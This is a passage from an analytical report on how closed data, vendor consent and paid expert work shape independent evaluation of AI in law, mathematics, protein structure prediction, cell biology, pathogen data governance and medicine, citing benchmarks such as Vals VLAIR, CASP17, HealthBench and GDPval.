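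The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, covered legal research and appeared in October 2025. Law firms wrote 200 questions with reference answers and expected sources. One of those firms was Paul Weiss, which Magesh and colleagues had criticized for testing Harvey's tool internally without publishing results. Vals did not show vendors the questions before the test. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who had produced it.

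The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. ChatGPT matched the three specialist tools' average of 80% on accuracy but scored six points lower on citing suitable sources. All but one of the participants did significantly worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, which may be the questions practising lawyers most want help with.

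The three specialist tools in Vals AI's legal research benchmark came from Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing from it. Vals tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication.

LexisNexis withdrew from every task in the first Vals report except legal research, which Vals then postponed. Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not opt in to the later research report and gave no reason. vLex agreed to take part but later withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools.

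These decisions don't show that the missing products would have done badly. A vendor might reasonably object to a test that asks single questions without follow-up if its tool is designed for longer work. But a right to withdraw can make the published scores unrepresentative. If five tools would have scored 80%, 75%, 70%, 65% and 60%, and the bottom two withdrew, the published average would be 75% instead of 70%.

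Vals also depended on vendors for access to their tools. Near the end of scoring, it found that one question named the wrong jurisdiction. The vendors had already cut off access, so Vals had to drop the question. Vals discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

A Singapore project avoided the problem of vendor consent by testing general-purpose models. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on a large legal test (Scale AI, 2026). *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presented the result, SG-LegalClarify, on 12 November.

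Legal professionals wrote 1,100 original questions about Singapore law, so the project needed no client files. In 760 of them, they left out facts that a model would need to answer. For instance, a question about the penalty for speeding might omit the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's demerit points. The model can ask a simulated user for the missing facts. Each of the 760 questions also has a version that includes the facts, for a total of 1,860 scenarios.

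The project tested 19 models against 12,546 criteria written by experts, and a panel of three AI judges scored the results. Without web search, the models met 53.8% of the mandatory criteria on average, and the best met 69.8%. Web search raised these figures to 63.0% and 77.8%. Models without web search asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. Even models that had web search and asked about every missing fact reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time.

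SG-LegalClarify is therefore good evidence that an evaluator with enough money can produce a large legal test even though client files are closed. But it didn't test legal products, so a law firm can't use it to judge whether Westlaw or Harvey would do better than the underlying models. Outsiders can't check the questions yet, since Scale has only said it plans to release some of them.

In a smaller project, the Singapore Academy of Law let the testing company Resaro assess its research assistant, LawNet AI, in a programme led by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes tests for incorrect, misleading and incomplete answers. Like the Vals reports, the assessment required the owner's cooperation, but it is a useful precedent for a professional body opening its own tool to an outside tester.

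### Which barriers are growing

Confidentiality is the oldest of the three barriers, and nothing in these cases suggests that it limits tests on real client work more than it did before language models. The Vals reports and SG-LegalClarify show that lawyers can write substitute questions, but it is harder to know whether these resemble the work that firms keep private.

Private control of case law also predates AI, and it may be weakening. Magesh and colleagues note that formerly proprietary legal material has recently entered the public domain. ChatGPT's accuracy in the Vals test suggests that a system with web access can now answer many research questions without a specialist database. Its lower score for sources suggests that the databases still matter. Evaluators also still need a reliable way to check whether a case has been overruled.

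Restricted access to products is the newest barrier because the products are new. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters introduced the tools covered by the academic test between October 2023 and January 2024. Access has since widened in some cases and narrowed in others. Thomson Reuters gave the Stanford team access after the team's earlier requests had failed, and it entered a tool in the first Vals report but stayed out of the second. The market leaders' absence from the second report is the clearest sign that the barrier is growing, although two reports are too few to establish a trend.

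This barrier may also be the easiest to remove, because it depends mostly on vendors' choices and contracts. The law school got its clause removed through negotiation, and a large firm could ask for the right to test a tool and publish the results. A solo lawyer or a legal aid office would have much less bargaining power.

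## Science: where the answers to test against come from

In law, the reference answer is usually a lawyer's opinion. Scientists can often use a proof or a measurement instead, which can settle a question that experts would otherwise argue about. Closing off data affects evaluators much more in some sciences than in others, because a proof can take almost no effort to check, while a measurement may take a laboratory months to make, and the laboratory decides who sees it.

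### Mathematics and proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before under fixed rules of logic. A person or an AI system writes the claim and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how long it is.

OpenAI's unreleased model solved ten open problems, and outsiders can check its proofs without access to the model. They also don't need reference answers, which didn't exist for these problems. FrontierMath, by contrast, needs answers that mathematicians have worked out in advance, and those can be wrong.

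Someone still has to read the claim itself, because a proof checker can't check whether it is the one people meant to prove. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Someone who entered the claim that *a* − *b* is never negative could get a valid proof of something that is false in ordinary arithmetic. A claim can also be true only because its conditions contradict each other. Nothing can satisfy such conditions, so the program will accept a proof of any conclusion drawn from them.

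A mathematician therefore has to compare the formal claim, and the definitions behind it, with the original problem, and check that the file doesn't assume something that still needed proof. This is usually much less work than refereeing the whole argument, and any qualified person can do it without OpenAI's help.

However, the proofs don't show how often the model fails. A model that solved 10 of 12 problems would be very different from one that solved 10 of 1,000, but an outsider who sees only the successes can't tell which it is. To measure a success rate, an evaluator would have to choose the problems and run the model on all of them, so in mathematics, closing off the model hinders evaluation more than closing off expert data does.

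### How CASP tests predictions of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Laboratories can measure the shape, and AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict it from the amino acid sequence. Researchers once tested prediction methods mainly on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias predictions toward the known answer, even when researchers are careful.

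The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, avoids the problem by using structures that nobody has published yet. CASP (2026) and its call for targets describe how the latest round, CASP17, worked:

1. Laboratories told the organizers about structures they had just solved or were about to solve. They agreed to keep the results out of papers, preprints, conferences and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, until the predictions were in.
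2. From late April to the end of July, the organizers published the sequences.
3. Research groups submitted their predicted structures over the summer.
4. The laboratories had until 1 September to hand over their measurements.
5. Independent assessors compared the predictions with the measurements. An assessor could not compete in the part of the contest they were judging.

The organizers publish all the predictions and scores, and most of the measured structures eventually become public. Outsiders can therefore examine the reference answers, which they can't do with a permanently private test set. Laboratories also give up little by taking part. They were going to do the experiment anyway, they delay publication by a few months at most, and the organizers invite them to co-author papers about the results. A laboratory can keep its structure confidential for longer if it wants to.

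Timing matters even more for AI agents that can search databases. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately without that access. Looking up related proteins is a normal part of predicting a structure, but an agent might find the answer if the target structure is public. Testing on unpublished structures prevents this.

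A new structure can still be an easy test if it closely resembles an old one. In *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that before a US programme began pushing for novelty in 2000, over 70% of newly solved structures had sequences at least 95% similar to earlier ones. CASP17 therefore asked for proteins without close known relatives. Its organizers generally did not want targets that AlphaFold 3 could already model well.

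That rule makes the contest better for finding weaknesses but worse for estimating ordinary performance. Drug developers who used CASP17 to estimate how often AlphaFold is right about a typical protein would get too low a figure. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a filter for hard cases can also let in faulty reference answers, such as a badly measured structure, though the risk is smaller when the reference is a measurement.

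### What CASP has found, and who pays for it

In the previous round, CASP16 in 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models of more than 150 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that early rounds tested whether the methods were useful at all, while recent ones mostly test how close the methods are to making experiments unnecessary.

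How well AI predicts a structure depends on the molecule. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) consider the problem largely solved for single proteins, apart from local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations. Complexes of several proteins are harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. For RNA and DNA, CASP reports that deep learning was usually no better than older methods, despite claims that it had solved the problem. Developers testing their own models on public structures could easily have missed this.

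The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had placed first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best candidate structure.

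Xinhua got the news from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team. Ranking first also doesn't show how accurate the predictions were. CASP's organizers had called immune complexes a major failure area for deep learning, and a team could rank first in that category and still get many of them wrong.

CASP's website names the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of NIH, as the contest's sponsor. According to *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a project description, the centre that runs the contest registers participants, finds and manages targets, and collects and checks the predictions. The laboratories, not the centre, do the experiments.

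In February 2026, CASP and four other organizations formed a consortium called BEACON to coordinate tests of AI in biology. Conscience's *Introducing BEACON* (2026) says that the consortium needs commitment from industry to sustain its work. Companies that sell prediction tools could then help fund the tests of those tools, which would make the rule against competitors acting as assessors more important.

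CASP obtained about 1,300 protein structures to use as targets in its first sixteen rounds, but the organizers say good targets have become harder to find now that they want only difficult cases. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures of proteins bound to possible drugs, and some have begun to pool them, but CASP can use only the structures that their owners offer.

### Biology that needs new experiments

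CASP works because laboratories already produce the answers for their own reasons. Much of biology lacks such data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report, says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

The shortage matters for biomedical foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of biological data and then use for many tasks. A single model might label cell types and predict what happens when a gene is switched off. Saez-Rodriguez, Schäfer and colleagues discuss how to test such models in a 2026 perspective, *Benchmarking biomedical foundation models*. In an interview (Allueva y Álava, *Benchmarking*, 2026), Saez-Rodriguez argues that developers have a conflict of interest if they build a method, choose the test and judge the result. He wants other people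 to do the final evaluation, on data the developers have never seen.

Someone has to pay for the data that AI predictions are tested against. For its 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in California, reduced the activity of chosen genes in six human cell lines and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that contestants received measurements of the untreated cells and a list of the chosen genes, and had to predict the changes. Arc used three of the cell lines for the public leaderboard and kept the other three for the final ranking.

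Arc followed CASP's pattern of withholding data temporarily, and has now released the full dataset from the 2025 challenge, including the part it had held back. But Arc had to produce the answers itself, and each new round will need more experiments. Arc also builds models of this kind, and NVIDIA, a sponsor that has developed biological models with Arc, worked on the scoring tool. Arc is therefore not an independent evaluator in the strict sense, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

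Even an expensive experiment may not give a clear answer. Schwartz and colleagues describe several reasons:

- Measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell. Researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a change, so they have to compare groups of cells.
- Some methods of altering genes damage the DNA, and the cell's repair response gets mixed up with the effect that researchers want to measure.
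- Cells in a dish may respond differently from cells in a body.

The choice of score can also change the result. Suppose that switching off a gene alters the activity of 100 genes out of 20,000. A useless model that always predicts "no change" would be right for 99.5% of the genes. Saez-Rodriguez says in the interview that, on one common measure, early foundation models for single cells did no better than simple linear models at predicting the effects of such changes, but that newer studies argue that they do better on other measures. Arc now combines six measures in its final ranking, partly because a narrow score encourages teams to optimize for it.

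According to Schwartz and colleagues, companies often treat the data used to train foundation models as a trade secret. An evaluator then can't tell whether a model has already seen the test experiment, or a similar one from the same laboratory. Outsiders also can't tell whether a new model does better than an old one because its design improved or because its developer just bought more data.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend that developers who offer a model only through their own servers provide certified information about its training data, logs of its evaluations, and audits for leaks. They also want dated copies of databases that keep changing, so that everyone knows what was available when. These measures would help, but outsiders would still have to trust any certificate that the developer wrote.

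Making all the data public would not ensure reliable evaluation either. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* examined public leaderboards for models that predict how the body absorbs, processes and reacts to drugs. It concluded that a high rank is not direct evidence that a model predicts well, because developers can fit their models to the public test answers, deliberately or not. The audit recommends hiding the answers and asking developers to submit models instead of results. Its authors also build such models, so they have an interest in how competitors rank, but they have published their code and data.

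Outsiders can do a lot of testing when they have both the models and the measurements. A team including Judith Bernett and Pascal Iversen built DrEval, a system for re-testing models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. BIONETS's *Paper published in Nature Communications* reports that the team found no model that worked under rigorous evaluation, in a field that published over 100 papers in 2025. Simple baselines did better than the complex models. The weakness was in how researchers had tested their models, and more private data would not have fixed it.

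### Publishers' limits on text mining

Evaluators also need journal articles in bulk, for example to test an AI tool that searches the scientific literature. A university subscription lets researchers read the articles, but the contract usually limits automated downloading.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive overrides some of these limits. Article 3 lets research organizations that have lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Publishers can't remove that right by contract. Article 4 lets everyone else mine works, including companies that sell AI audits, but copyright owners can opt out.

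Neither article has an exemption for testing AI. A university team that ran 500 papers through a model on its own computers and scored the answers could reasonably argue that it was mining the papers for research. Its argument would be weaker if it sent the papers to a developer's server, because the developer would then also have copies. A commercial tester would need the publisher's permission if the publisher had opted out. The United States has no equivalent exception for mining, so evaluators there depend on the contract and on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

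Publishers have little commercial reason to offer an exemption without being asked. Wiley and Taylor & Francis already sell their content to AI developers, and a loosely written exemption could give them the same content for free. An exemption that covered only a few hundred articles and barred the developer from keeping them would carry less risk. Evaluators can also use open-access articles, but a tool that does well on those might do worse in fields that publish mostly behind paywalls.

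### Proposals to restrict pathogen data

Some biological data might help people build weapons. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
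| 1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, with a trusted research environment |
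| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced dangerous traits, from viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with a trusted research environment |

The proposal is based on evidence that a model can lose abilities when data is removed from its training. The developers of ESM3, an AI model for proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, had a similar weakness after its developers excluded many viruses. Some of the researchers who made the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

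That experiment supports the proposal but shows its limits, because the researchers could still get the excluded data and add it back. The rules would cover only newly created data, not what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also admit that some models predict how well a virus will replicate from sequences alone. If that works widely, restricting data on particular traits would achieve less than they hope.

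A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would set the rules in the United States. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related paper in *Science*, also calls for narrow restrictions that governments regularly reassess. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues, however, describe an endorsement of data controls in general, made at a conference on biotechnology.

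One objection is that controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal overall but raises this question about the early months of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognized the outbreak, but the first researchers to study an unfamiliar virus might still have to wait for access.

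The proposal could also make it harder to test AI models for biological risk. Testing whether a model can predict which changes make a virus more dangerous requires reliable measurements of those changes, and new measurements would fall into levels 3 and 4. Testers would have to apply for access like any other researcher. The proposal suggests that a secure environment could require safety evaluations before a model trained there leaves, but that wouldn't cover models trained elsewhere.

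As with patient records, testers could bring a downloadable model into the secure environment but would struggle with a commercial one, because the environment is cut off from the internet and the developer may not hand over the model. Testers could face a second barrier if developers follow NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which proposes that developers verify users before granting access to riskier tools. Testers might then need separate approvals for the data and the model.

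The restrictions would help testers in one way, because developers could not easily train on data kept in a secure environment. But testers could never publish the answers, as CASP does in its last step, because that would release the hazardous data. Outsiders would have to rely on the few people with access to say whether the answers were right.

| Field | Source of ground truth | What is closed | What outsiders can check |
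|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker, plus an expert who reads the claim | Often the model | Every published proof, but not the success rate |
| Protein structure | Measurements that laboratories lend before publication | The measurements, usually for a few months | The predictions and scores, and the answers once they are public |
| Cell biology and drug discovery | New experiments that someone has to fund | Held-back results and many models' training data | Released results, but often not whether a model had seen similar data |
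| Hazardous pathogen data, as proposed | Measurements of dangerous traits | New data at the higher levels, with no planned release | Approved scores, unless they get access themselves |

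## Whether hired experts can replace data from practice

Some people argue that closing off hospital and law firm records does little harm to evaluation, because evaluators can pay professionals to write realistic cases and judge the answers. A physician can invent a patient with a bleeding ulcer, and a lawyer can invent a company that wants to break its lease. Experts can't supply some scientific data this way, such as how easily a mutated virus spreads, because someone has to measure it.

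Invented cases have some advantages over records. Evaluators can publish them or send them to a developer's server without exposing a patient or client. Writers can include emergencies that a hospital might treat only once a year, and several models and human professionals can answer the same case. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 such cases, drawn at random from a larger local pool. Blinded panels of physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and other qualities. The researchers came from research institutes, universities and the non-profit health organization PATH, not from the models' developers, so independent evaluators can use this approach.

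### Who hires the experts, and on what terms

AI companies are major customers for expert work. According to Rutgers, they used to rely on scraped web pages and low-paid workers doing simple labelling, but they now buy complex demonstrations of professional work. A few large data firms hire experts as hourly contractors and sell the results to the AI companies. This account draws on a study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol of social media posts by five data firms and their chief executives, and of 29 podcasts those executives appeared on in 2025. The study is good evidence of how the sellers describe the business, but it didn't survey the experts.

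Job listings give some idea of what hired experts are paid. Mercor's *Contract Lawyer* offers US lawyers $90 to $120 an hour to create, review and evaluate realistic commercial contracts for an AI company. Mercor's *Intellectual Property Lawyer* offers $100 to $120 an hour for building a lawyer's entire digital workspace, including client memos, patent drafts and email threads, and designing tasks that require searching it. The AI company presumably pays more, because Mercor has to cover its own costs.

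It is harder to tell how many suitable experts are available. Mercor advertises more than 5 million, while an investor's profile by Contrary Research gives a figure of over 30,000. The two figures may cover different groups, such as everyone who has signed up and those who have passed the company's screening, a 20-minute video interview conducted by an AI system. An evaluator who needs ten kidney specialists can't learn much from either number.

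The contracts also restrict the experts. An October 2024 version of Mercor's *Terms of service* barred them from working directly for any client Mercor had introduced them to, even unpaid, until two years after their engagement ended. The clause would not stop a physician from helping an independent evaluator, unless Mercor had introduced them.

Hired experts often don't control the data they produce. The data firms sell it, and OpenAI owns the 300 FrontierMath problems it commissioned. Prices can also be secret. Alibaba, which produced *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese counterpart to HealthBench, reports only an approximate construction cost of 1.6 million yuan because its supplier contracts are confidential.

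That total looks surprisingly low given the hours involved. Alibaba estimates that physicians spent about 8 hours writing an easy case and 16 hours writing a hard one, or roughly 29,600 hours for all 2,500 cases, and that independent review took another 5,000 to 10,000 hours. The total cost comes to 40 to 46 yuan an hour, or about $6. Either the physicians earned very little or the estimates of their hours are too high. At $105 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range for contract lawyers, the same work would cost about $4 million.

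AI companies have also looked for real documents. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026) describes a project, first reported by WIRED, in which OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI asked contractors to upload work from their past or current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, the companies wanted the actual files along with the original request, and OpenAI supplied a tool for removing private information. Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 warned that the project relies on contractors to recognize what is confidential. A former employer may also own the file.

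By contrast, Mercor's *Legal Expert* listing promises that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer or client. If invented documents were a complete substitute for real ones, OpenAI would have had little reason to take the legal risk. It may have wanted the files mainly for training, but the project still suggests that a company that could afford plenty of invented work saw some extra value in real documents.

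### What the money has produced

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to test models on work from many professions. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a similar project by the Chinese company ByteDance. In July 2026, China News Service reported the launch of MedXIAOHE, a set of difficult medical cases from Xiaohe Health.

| Evaluation set | Publisher | Size | Who wrote it |
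|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI | 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria | Models wrote most of the conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria |
| GDPval | OpenAI | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience |
| XpertBench | ByteDance | 1,346 tasks in seven fields | Researchers and practitioners, who revised criteria drafted by AI |
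| ClinConsensus | Alibaba | 2,500 cases, with 75,000 criteria | 141 physicians, who invented cases or adapted real ones |
| MedXIAOHE 1.0 | Xiaohe Health | 1,000 questions in 30 specialties | Teams of medical specialists |

According to *ClinConsensus*, models generated most of the conversations in HealthBench, and physicians mainly contributed the scoring criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. But *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a paper about a clinical AI assistant, calls HealthBench's contents "real-world clinical conversations".

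HealthBench adds up the points an answer earns and loses, so good advice can compensate for bad. Suppose an answer to the woman with the bleeding ulcer could earn up to 50 points. If it earns 45 for a clear explanation but loses 10 for giving the wrong date to restart her blood thinner, it scores 70%. A safe answer with fewer useful details could get the same score. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing test based on medical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for not explaining why one criterion counts for more than another.

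*ClinConsensus* scores each case on 30 criteria and gives an answer no credit until it meets ten of them. The tenth earns 1/21 of full credit, as does each one after that. This stops a model from getting a respectable average through scattered correct remarks. But all 30 criteria count equally, so a dangerous dose lowers the score no more than a missing reminder about follow-up.

GDPval tasks require finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. Patwardhan and colleagues used nine comparisons per task on 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons for each model. Each comparison took over an hour on average,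 so testing one model would cost about $300,000 at $150 an hour.

For XpertBench, ByteDance had Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the criteria for each task, and experts then revised them. This is cheaper and saves time, but an expert editing a plausible list may not notice what is missing. ByteDance reports scores on only 245 of the 1,346 tasks, because experts had to prepare model judgments for each one. Too few of those tasks concerned healthcare for *Xpertbench* to report a separate result, so its headline scores reveal little about how models perform in medicine.

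MedXIAOHE is the hardest to assess because China News Service's account reads like a promotion and gives no scores or measure of how often the experts agreed. The organizers identify a real weakness in older tests, which rely on textbooks and exam questions and contain too few patients with several serious illnesses. They say MedXIAOHE also tests whether a model can handle the scattered information and confusing timelines of real medical records.

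### What written cases leave out

Case writers choose what to include, and their choices can remove the hardest part of a practitioner's job. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* used written cases that excluded major additional illnesses and included all the necessary information. The paper acknowledges that models may therefore have scored higher than they would in practice. A writer who applied the same rule to the woman with the ulcer might have left out the condition she was taking a blood thinner for, and with it the question of when to restart the drug.

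GDPval leaves out tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Its prompts also explain the task in full, whereas a professional often has to work out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of fuller prompts by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average, for example by removing directions to the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Since the underlying tasks stayed the same, this is direct evidence that explaining the task in full raises scores.

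Real records are also long, which makes them harder for models to use. *LLMs for clinical risk prediction* (2024) describes an earlier study in which models diagnosed patients from real clinical data significantly less well than physicians did, and giving a model more information could make its diagnosis worse. Those models are now old, but *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found a similar problem more recently in obstetrics and gynaecology. It matched decision rules from textbooks and guidelines to patients' electronic records, then asked models what to do at a given point, hiding everything recorded later. Accuracy fell as the records grew longer and the evidence more complicated.

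Models that made one wrong decision about a patient were more likely to make another about the same patient later. A set of unrelated short cases can't reveal this pattern. If a model gets 5% of its decisions wrong, a hospital would want to know whether those errors are spread across all its patients or concentrated among the few with the most complicated histories.

The largest measured gap appears when real users are added. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from one of three models or any source they would normally use at home.

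| | Models alone | People using the models | People using their usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Significantly more often than people using the models |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The conversations show how this happened. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant began with only part of the relevant information, and some participants ignored correct suggestions. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

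Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual cheap substitutes for testing with real people, did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. When another model played the patient, the simulated patients got better results than real people did, and their scores were only weakly related to the human ones.

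The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Today's models may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap could now be smaller. The participants were also acting out invented cases, so the study doesn't quite compare invented cases with practice. Bean and colleagues needed good cases and ordinary people to use the models, but no hospital records, to find a serious problem.

Clinicians' behaviour is harder to reproduce. In the Kenyan clinics, staff let more than half of the harmful AI recommendations into their final notes. A written case could have led the AI to give the same bad advice, but it would not have shown whether a busy clinician would accept that advice. Studies in real clinical settings are rare. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a review that found only one such study testing AI for medication safety.

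Each of these comparisons changes more than the source of the cases. The models, tasks and scoring often differ too, so nobody can subtract a standard amount from a score on written cases to predict performance in practice. But scores on written cases fairly consistently overstate that performance, since models tend to do better on short, complete cases than on messy ones.

### When the experts disagree

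Hiring experts doesn't guarantee a clear answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Stricter screening of physicians would therefore achieve little. When the researchers removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

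Better-written criteria might help more, but probably not much. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters interpreted vague criteria inconsistently. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often about criteria that called for a value judgment, but this feature and two other simple ones together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. If they disagreed on 20% of the clear cases, for example, they would disagree on about 39% of the unclear ones. They did not disagree more on cases where medicine has no settled answer than on clear ones. Writers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the facts a physician would normally look up, but this also makes the case tidier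 than those in practice.

Disagreement between experts also makes models harder to compare. In GDPval, two experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, ties are impossible and the experts err independently, then each expert is right about 82% of the time. A model that did better work than the human on 60% of tasks would then win only about 56% of the comparisons. The ranking would usually stay the same, but the model's lead would look smaller than it was.

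Experts working from real records also disagree, as the researchers found with the myeloma questions, but a real patient's later history, such as a stroke or a recovery, may settle the disagreement. An invented patient has no later history, so the evaluator can check the experts' answer only against the opinions of other experts.

Even good physicians may score badly on other physicians' criteria. To set its threshold of ten, Alibaba asked physicians at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases and had a separate group grade the answers, which met 34% of the criteria on average. The 11 AI models averaged between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full set, but a different grader scored them. Physicians also often write briefly and leave out things they would say in person, while a model that writes at length has more chances to meet the criteria, so the higher scores don't show that the models were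 better doctors.

### Who pays for the test

Most of the companies behind these evaluation sets sell or build the models they test. OpenAI presented a later set, HealthBench Professional, together with its product ChatGPT for Clinicians. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes a medical AI model that is built on ByteDance's Seed model and has the same name as Xiaohe Health's test. ByteDance's Xpert platform recruited the experts for XpertBench and also supplies training data, so it has a conflict of interest like Scale AI's.

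The published results do not suggest that developers crudely favour their own models. The best model in GDPval was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts judged at least as good as the human's on 47.6% of tasks. ByteDance ranked its own Doubao 2.0 Pro third with 64.5%, behind models from Anthropic (66.2%) and OpenAI (64.8%), though the gaps between these three are probably too small to establish an order on 245 tasks.

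But developers, like vendors of legal AI, can still choose tasks that favour their products. They also get to study the failures before outsiders do. OpenAI has released 220 of the GDPval tasks, but outsiders cannot use the other 1,100.

The market for experts creates new closed data. Privacy law may make a hospital's notes unavailable, but an invented case doesn't need that protection. If outsiders can't see it, that is usually because somebody paid for it or wants to keep the test secret. *ClinConsensus* is more open than most, but its public release covers only the 900 easiest cases and omits the reference answers. Researchers can request the rest for non-commercial work, which would exclude a company that sells audits.

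HealthBench shows the benefit of releasing more data. It was built with the help of 262 physicians, and the developers of DR. INFO could run their assistant on its 1,000 hardest conversations without hiring their own. They reported a score of 0.68, compared with 0.40 to 0.46 for GPT-5. But they were testing their own product, and they acknowledge that it could search medical sources while GPT-5 could not. A public set lets an independent evaluator repeat such a comparison on equal terms, as long as the models haven't been trained on the questions.

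### The bargaining power of experts

Nick Vincent argues in *Evaluation Data Leverage* that the need for fresh tests gives professionals power over AI companies. A company that says its product can do a lawyer's research has to compare the product's work with a lawyer's. If lawyers organized and refused to take part, the company could not support the claim. Vincent expects such refusals to work best in professions with strong organizations, such as medicine and law. Ordinary office workers have less power because their employers usually own what they produce and can turn it into test data without asking them.

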